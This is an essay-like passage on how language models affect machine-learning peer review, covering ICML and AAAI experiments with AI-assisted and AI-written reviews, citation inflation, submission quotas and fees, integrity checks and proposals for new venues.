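ICML also tested whether the choice of policy affected the results. The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and randomly moved a tenth to the conservative one.

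| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated the reviews written under the permissive policy slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer. Only the difference in length was statistically significant.

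The researchers also randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers. Of ICML's 24,661 submissions, only 940 had reviews from both groups. On those papers, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

This is good evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly affects average scores. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because many reviewers ignored their policy. A rough estimate of the effect of using AI is

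effect of AI use = difference in scores ÷ difference in the share of reviewers using AI

An AI-text detector classified 51.8% of a sample of reviews from the conservative group as at least partly AI-written, compared with 64.6% from the permissive group, a gap of only 12.8 percentage points. Dividing the top of the confidence interval by that gap gives 0.071 ÷ 0.128, or about 0.55. AI-written text could therefore have raised or lowered a review's score by about half a point on average without the experiment detecting it.

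The survey suggests a much wider gap in use of any kind, 22.5% versus 91.5%, which would put the limit at about 0.1 points. But the survey included reviewers who had chosen their own policy, and respondents may not have answered honestly. The detector also makes mistakes, especially with text that a person wrote and a model polished.

Average scores also can't show whether language models changed which papers did well. If language models led reviewers to score tidy papers higher and strange ones lower, the average could stay the same.

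### Reviews written by AI

The largest test of AI-written reviews, described by the editors of the Alignment journal in an overview of such tools, took place at the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a general AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine quality measures. The AI reviews did especially well at finding technical errors.

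The AI reviews were worse at judging importance. Their typical faults were weak judgement of novelty and significance, nitpicking, and some misreadings. About half of the human reviewers said the AI had missed things people would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of a paper.

Other tests suggest that AI is useful for checking. Dudík mentions an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a flaw that the organisers had planted, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find certain flaws. At ICLR in 2025, software read more than 20,000 reviews and sent reviewers private suggestions for improving them. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

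In a smaller comparison of overall ratings, The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, found that the best AI models agreed with human evaluators about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The comparison had no more than 45 pairs of evaluations, so the result is very uncertain. Matching the level of agreement among humans also isn't a demanding standard, given how much reviewers disagree. None of these tests measured whether the papers that AI preferred later influenced anyone.

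### The taste of a few models

In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder accepts that language models now check soundness better than the average reviewer, but fears that if they also judged importance, researchers would all end up tailoring their papers to a few models that favor similar work.

Authors could easily tailor a paper to such a reviewer by running the model on drafts and revising until it recommended acceptance. An unusual paper that the model kept rejecting might not reach a conference. Like Lawrence, Wilder sees an advantage in the inconsistency of human committees, and thinks it gives machine-learning researchers more freedom than economists, whose journals are more tightly controlled.

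The concern that authors will start to write alike is plausible, because committees of language models agreed with one another more than the human committees at NeurIPS did, and software can already rewrite a paper to suit criteria that predict citations. These results don't show that authors have started to do so.

Wilder proposes separating the job of checking papers from the job of recommending them. Language models would certify that papers are sound. Researchers would train their own models to recommend papers they would like, and other people could subscribe to the recommendations of anyone whose taste they trusted. Because a model can process every paper, unknown authors might get a better chance than they do when researchers compete for attention on social media.

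This is one of the better ideas for directing attention, because researchers could start using it without replacing a conference. But most people might subscribe to the same few famous researchers, and recommendations built on the same two or three models could miss the same papers. Wilder would also give credit for spotting papers that later become widely recognised, but that credit could become self-fulfilling, like LeCun's karma.

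### Different standards for different papers

NeurIPS has tried to get human reviewers to value more kinds of papers. NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types, and expected most papers to be "General". "Theory" papers rest on proofs and mathematical analysis, and "Use-Inspired" papers address a specific practical need, often with help from experts in that area. "Negative Results" papers try to explain a negative finding. "Concept & Feasibility" papers present a very new idea that could have a large benefit but that no single paper could fully test.

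The last type addresses the old complaint that committees prefer a small, tidy advance to an original idea with incomplete experiments. NeurIPS sets a high standard of originality and significance for these papers. That is sensible, but reviewers must then rely on their guesses about importance, which have predicted later citations only weakly. Authors might also use the label to excuse thin experiments, and a paper with a bold idea and few experiments is easy to write with AI. The types may help reviewers apply fairer standards, but they don't reduce the number of papers to read.

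### Machine-written papers and citation counts

Citation counts need no reviewers, but a flood of papers inflates them, because every new paper has a reference list, whether a person or an AI wrote it. arXiv's monthly submissions are nearly twice what they were in 2024, so a new paper has many more papers that could cite it than an older one had at the same age. Comparing papers only with others from the same year removes most of this inflation.

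Distortion within a year is harder to fix. Suppose people cite a famous paper 50 times and a good specialist paper 25 times, and machine-written papers then add another 75 citations. If the new citations are split in the same proportions, the totals become 100 and 50, and the famous paper still has twice as many. If 70 go to the famous paper and 5 to the specialist one, the totals become 120 and 30, and the famous paper has four times as many. A language model could plausibly widen the gap in this way by suggesting the papers it has encountered most often.

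Splitting a study into several papers can also raise citation counts. A team that publishes one study as four papers can cite its own earlier work four times instead of once, and the four papers can cite one another.

The clearest measured effects on citation counts come from deliberate cheating. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues used ChatGPT-written papers to make an invented researcher look highly cited. Such cases show that fake papers can inflate a count, but not how much ordinary authors' use of AI has changed the counts of honest papers.

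Early citation counts are the most vulnerable to a flood of papers. Church and colleagues found that early citations predicted later ones well, but their data came from 2016 to 2020, before language models could write convincing papers. arXiv lets each person post two papers a month, so one person would need five months to post ten papers citing the same work, but five people could now do it in one month. The limit gives citation counts a little protection, though a cheat could use a preprint site with laxer rules.

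Large citation counts built up over several years are still fairly hard to fake. They remain useful for finding important work, but mainly older work.

### Quotas and fees

Papers that take little effort and inconsistent reviewing make each other worse. If a careless paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of getting at least one accepted is about 10% for someone who submits two and 64% for someone who submits 20. The extra papers tire reviewers and make their decisions less reliable, which encourages more careless submissions. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica (2026) calls this the "review death spiral" and reports that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19.

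TMLR has responded with a yearly submission quota for each author. In the example, a quota of two removes most of the gain from submitting in bulk. Such quotas protect the reviewers' time that certification depends on, while arXiv's limit mainly helps distribution by keeping the queue short for everyone else. A quota that counts a paper against every author is harder to evade than one that counts it only against the submitter, but it is tougher on supervisors with many students.

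A submission fee would let productive researchers submit as many papers as they could pay for, but the price is hard to set. A fee of $1, roughly what an AI review cost at AAAI, would deter almost nobody. The editors of the Alignment journal put the cost of a specialised AI report at about $30. If the fee matched that, someone with 100 machine-written papers would owe $3,000. A paper mill could pass the fee on to its customers, but a student without a grant would have to pay it personally. Quotas seem fairer unless the organisers waive fees for people who can't afford them.

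### Checking honesty separately from worth

Software can look for plagiarism, invented references and missing code without deciding whether a paper is any good. Jessica distinguishes these integrity checks from using statistical significance or advance registration of a study's plan as signs of good science. Once reviewers reward such signs, authors produce more of them and neglect work that the software doesn't measure, such as better theory or exploratory research.

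Authors can game integrity checks too, as noted in the post. But gaming a check for invented references at least means removing those references, while gaming a test of worth may not improve the paper at all. This is a good reason to automate integrity checks and to be cautious about automating tests of worth.

Avasthi wants arXiv to ask for evidence that the work took place, such as raw data, code and version histories, and to handle papers that supply it faster. That would expose an experiment made up in 54 seconds. It wouldn't stop an AI agent from running a real but pointless experiment and keeping perfect records, and a mathematician may have nothing to attach except the proof. These checks protect certification in a narrow sense, by making papers more likely to be honest.

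### Raffel's three venues

The first and most ridiculous of the three new kinds of venue Raffel offers is a journal that takes only handwritten submissions, including the diagrams, by post. This would protect reviewers' attention by making submission laborious again. Someone could still copy out an AI's paper by hand, but the tedium would discourage people from doing it often. The handwriting rule would also exclude some people with disabilities and make every paper harder to search and reuse.

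The second is a fully automatic journal. AI would review each paper and decide within minutes, and authors would pay a modest fee to cover the cost. Raffel thinks that acceptance could show that a paper meets the most basic requirements. Even this limited certification might draw machine-written papers away from human reviewers. But publishing in such a journal would add little to a CV, so ambitious authors would presumably still try NeurIPS first.

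The third is the most promising for finding important work. A committee would invite talks from researchers who had published something influential in the past year or so, and nobody could submit their own paper. Committee members would nominate researchers and check one another's nominations. As in Bengio's plan, they could judge a paper by what other researchers had done with it. The strong link between early and later citations suggests that a year is often long enough to judge a paper's influence, provided that the committee considers more than raw citation counts.

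Such a conference would direct attention without making anyone review thousands of submissions. It would miss good papers that no committee member had come across, so it would work better if members deliberately searched for neglected work. It would also give credit too late to help doctoral students who are about to apply for jobs.
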